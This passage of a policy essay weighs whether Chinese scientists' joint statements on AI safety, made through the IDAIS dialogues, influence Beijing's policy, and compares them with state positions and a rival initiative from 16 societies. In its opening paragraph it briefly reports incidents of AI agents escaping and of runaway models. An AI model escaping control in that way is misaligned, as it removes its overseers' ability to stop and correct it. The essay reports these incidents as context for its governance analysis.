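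Chan sees limited signs of change on cyberattacks and loss of control, but he connects them with recent events. China's security services became more concerned after Anthropic announced Mythos, and after an American company used AI to build an experimental tool that could take over WeChat accounts. A senior official at the CAC warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American incidents. By Chan's account, the escape of OpenAI's agents influenced thinking in Beijing more than five joint statements did.

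The scientists' defenders can reasonably reply that officials understand an incident better if somebody has already explained what it might mean. Sheehan gives this some support. He attributes the change in the Chinese debate largely to the technology itself, but also to groups inside China that kept raising the subject and gained some attention from the leadership. If he is right, the scientists had some influence, but less than the technology did.

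Singer and colleagues offer a diplomatic explanation for the state's support of CnAISDA, which is that China wants a place in global talks. This also weakens the case that the statements have influenced policy. They noticed that CnAISDA's website appeared to exist only in English, and an organisation meant to change Chinese companies' behaviour would need to address them in Chinese. Still, the government may have backed the group to join talks abroad and then found its advice useful at home.

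Others are more sceptical. A 2025 article in the newsletter Geopolitechs said that academics were still debating AI governance intensely, but that many of their discussions seemed to have "limited influence on actual policymaking". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is largely unwilling to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety, according to the Hürriyet Daily News article *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

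China's existing AI rules support the sceptics, because they show that the government readily places burdens on companies when it considers a danger important. It makes them test models for forbidden content and label AI-generated material, and in 2026 it restricted chatbots that behave like human companions. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories' tests for frontier risks were "nowhere near the level" of American ones, and he thought the burden of complying with existing rules was one reason. The state has the power to require frontier tests and an established system for doing so, but it has used them mainly for other risks.

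The Chinese government has also accepted limits on new AI laws. In 2026 it signed the Carolina Principles at a meeting of G20 ministers. The principles discourage AI-specific laws except where existing laws fail to cover something new, as Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reported. A duty to report a runaway model could probably fall under that exception, so the principles do not rule out the Venice measures. But a government preparing to adopt those measures would have had little reason to sign.

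Even policies that appear to sacrifice economic gain can have other explanations. Kendra Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, sees China's tighter rules, willingness to slow model releases and resistance to Nvidia's chips as parts of one long-term strategy to supply the developing world with AI systems and shape the global rules. A delayed release could therefore serve China's economic interests, meet the London signatories' demands, or both.

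The incident channel with the United States, seemingly the best example of an IDAIS idea that became policy, is weak evidence of influence because the idea is hardly distinctive: rival governments have long used hotlines. In May 2026, experts at CISS, the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying founded, proposed ways to communicate about AI incidents, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. The two governments announced a channel four months later, so the timing fits, and there is a plausible route by which the idea could have reached policymakers.

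The initiative also seems to have come mainly from Washington. Sheehan thought the American side was pushing AI as a subject before the May summit. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalled in the same interview that Beijing at first reacted coldly to talks on AI safety, but agreed after realising that the world expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside.

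### How the state may use the dialogues

The state could also influence the scientists, since many of the Chinese participants work in state institutions. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the party's goals of using AI to build national strength severely constrain individual scientists and companies. It adds that some of what the Chinese state calls AI safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. For instance, a filter that removes criticism of the party counts as a safety measure in China.

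The dialogues benefit the Chinese state by giving its institutions regular contact with leading Western researchers while American sanctions restrict some scientific exchange. They also support the government's claim to be a responsible AI power, and they may provide it with information. Melanie Hart, an American specialist on China, said that Beijing had used official AI talks under Joe Biden mainly "to gather information about the United States", and that it had often sent diplomats without technical expertise, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Hart was describing government talks, but if she is right, Beijing is presumably also interested in what Chinese professors hear at dialogues such as the one in Venice.

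State newspapers can also use experts to prepare the public for a policy. On 24 September 2026, the day before the White House announced the incident channel, China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) quoted two scholars from CISS. Sun Chenghao suggested that the two countries name responsible departments and decide which incidents require notification. Zhou Bo proposed a crisis mechanism with clear conditions for contact. Officials must have negotiated most of the announcement by then, so the article almost certainly did not give them the idea. The scholars may have known what was coming, or the editors may have asked them about the obvious subject that week.

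There are good reasons to doubt that the dialogues merely serve the state. The Chinese signatories have accepted proposals that no Chinese official has endorsed, including international audits of national regulations and delays for dangerous open-weight models. A government dictating their positions would probably have left these out. Yao and others were also worried about AI risk before such concern was useful to Chinese diplomacy.

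This reply would be stronger if the proposals had required the government to give something up. Officials can enjoy the goodwill without doing anything about an audit. But the government may have given the scientists some influence by using them. If Beijing sends Yao and Xue abroad to represent responsible Chinese science, it also raises their standing at home, which makes them harder to ignore when the next drafting committee meets.

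### Whom the signatories speak for

The signatories are a small, fairly senior group centred on Tsinghua. Their views are not typical even of prominent Chinese scientists. At WAIC in July 2024, Yao and Zhou Bowen called for research to shift urgently towards safety, while Gao Wen, who had warned of an AI catastrophe three years earlier, described human-level AI as a distant possibility. Sheehan found that most of China's technical work on AI safety came from leading universities and relatively little from the largest AI companies.

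The lack of clear support from company leaders is an important gap, since they would have to carry out most of the proposals. Chan notes that founders of Chinese AI companies, unlike Sam Altman in the past, do not describe superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Tsinghua CISS sees the beginnings of a consensus, because DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie have recently spoken in public about human-level AI and safety evaluation. These observations are compatible, since an executive can favour careful testing and still think that talk of extinction is exaggerated.

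Younger educated people were not especially worried either. In a 2024 survey of students at elite Chinese universities, misaligned AI came last among the suggested causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. The Jamestown Foundation, which published the results, reports that 43 per cent opposed a worldwide six-month pause in the development of large AI systems and 35 per cent supported it. But about 61 per cent thought that safe AI development would require China and the United States to cooperate. The students thus had some sympathy for the signatories' call for international cooperation, but did not share their main fear. The survey was taken two years before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

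The scientists who signed the statements are unrepresentative, so their signatures are poor evidence of what Chinese scientists in general believe or of how much support a strict rule would have. They can still be influential or right.

### The 16 societies' initiative and the Chinese audience

On 13 April 2026, four days before the London meeting began, 16 Chinese scientific societies published an initiative on the global governance of AI. The societies belong to the China Association for Science and Technology, an official umbrella body, and cover fields such as automation, electronics and computer science. They presumably represent far more researchers than the IDAIS signatories, although an official initiative does not show what individual members think.

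According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*, the societies want all countries to take part equally in AI research and governance. They oppose "technological hegemony, academic barriers, exclusive 'small circles,'" and unreasonable monopolies. They also regard security as a baseline for research, but Xinhua's account mentions no red lines, incident reports, safety cases or plans for an AI emergency. The societies want to help the public judge accurately how far the technology has come, which could mean calming fears about its risks as easily as raising them.

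In late March the association and several societies had boycotted a leading international AI conference because its organisers, citing an American sanctions list, had barred certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers. A researcher in that position already faces exclusion, while loss of control over AI is a possible future problem. The 16 societies wrote mainly about protecting scientists' and countries' access to research, whereas the London signatories wrote mainly about keeping dangerous capabilities from people who should not have them.

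A Chinese scientist could agree with both texts, and equal participation in governance might make shared safety rules easier to accept. The two texts conflict when safety requires restrictions, because vetted access to a powerful model can look much like an exclusive circle to those outside it. The societies' language is also much closer to official policy, which supports safety and opposes technological barriers. Chinese officials who want a scientific endorsement of their existing position could get one from the 16 societies with fewer inconvenient demands.

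The IDAIS signatories also voice their fears inside China. At WAIC in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said that humans had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In March that year, Zeng told Concordia AI that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. Both warnings are at least as strong as anything in the joint statements.

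Some Chinese experts are closer to the government than to their foreign colleagues on open-source AI. In her newspaper article about the launch of CnAISDA, Fu Ying defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She conceded that they might be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, by contrast, signed the London declaration, which calls for dangerous open models to be delayed.

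The main difference between the Chinese debate and the joint statements seems to be who gains power. Zhou Hui could argue in a Chinese journal that the State Council should be able to halt a company's AI research, because this would strengthen the central government. Registration, incident reporting and tripwires would also strengthen it if the reports and alarms went to Chinese regulators. An international audit, however, would let outsiders judge the Chinese state's own rules. If Beijing adopts any more of the signatories' demands, it will probably begin with those that give its officials more control over developers.
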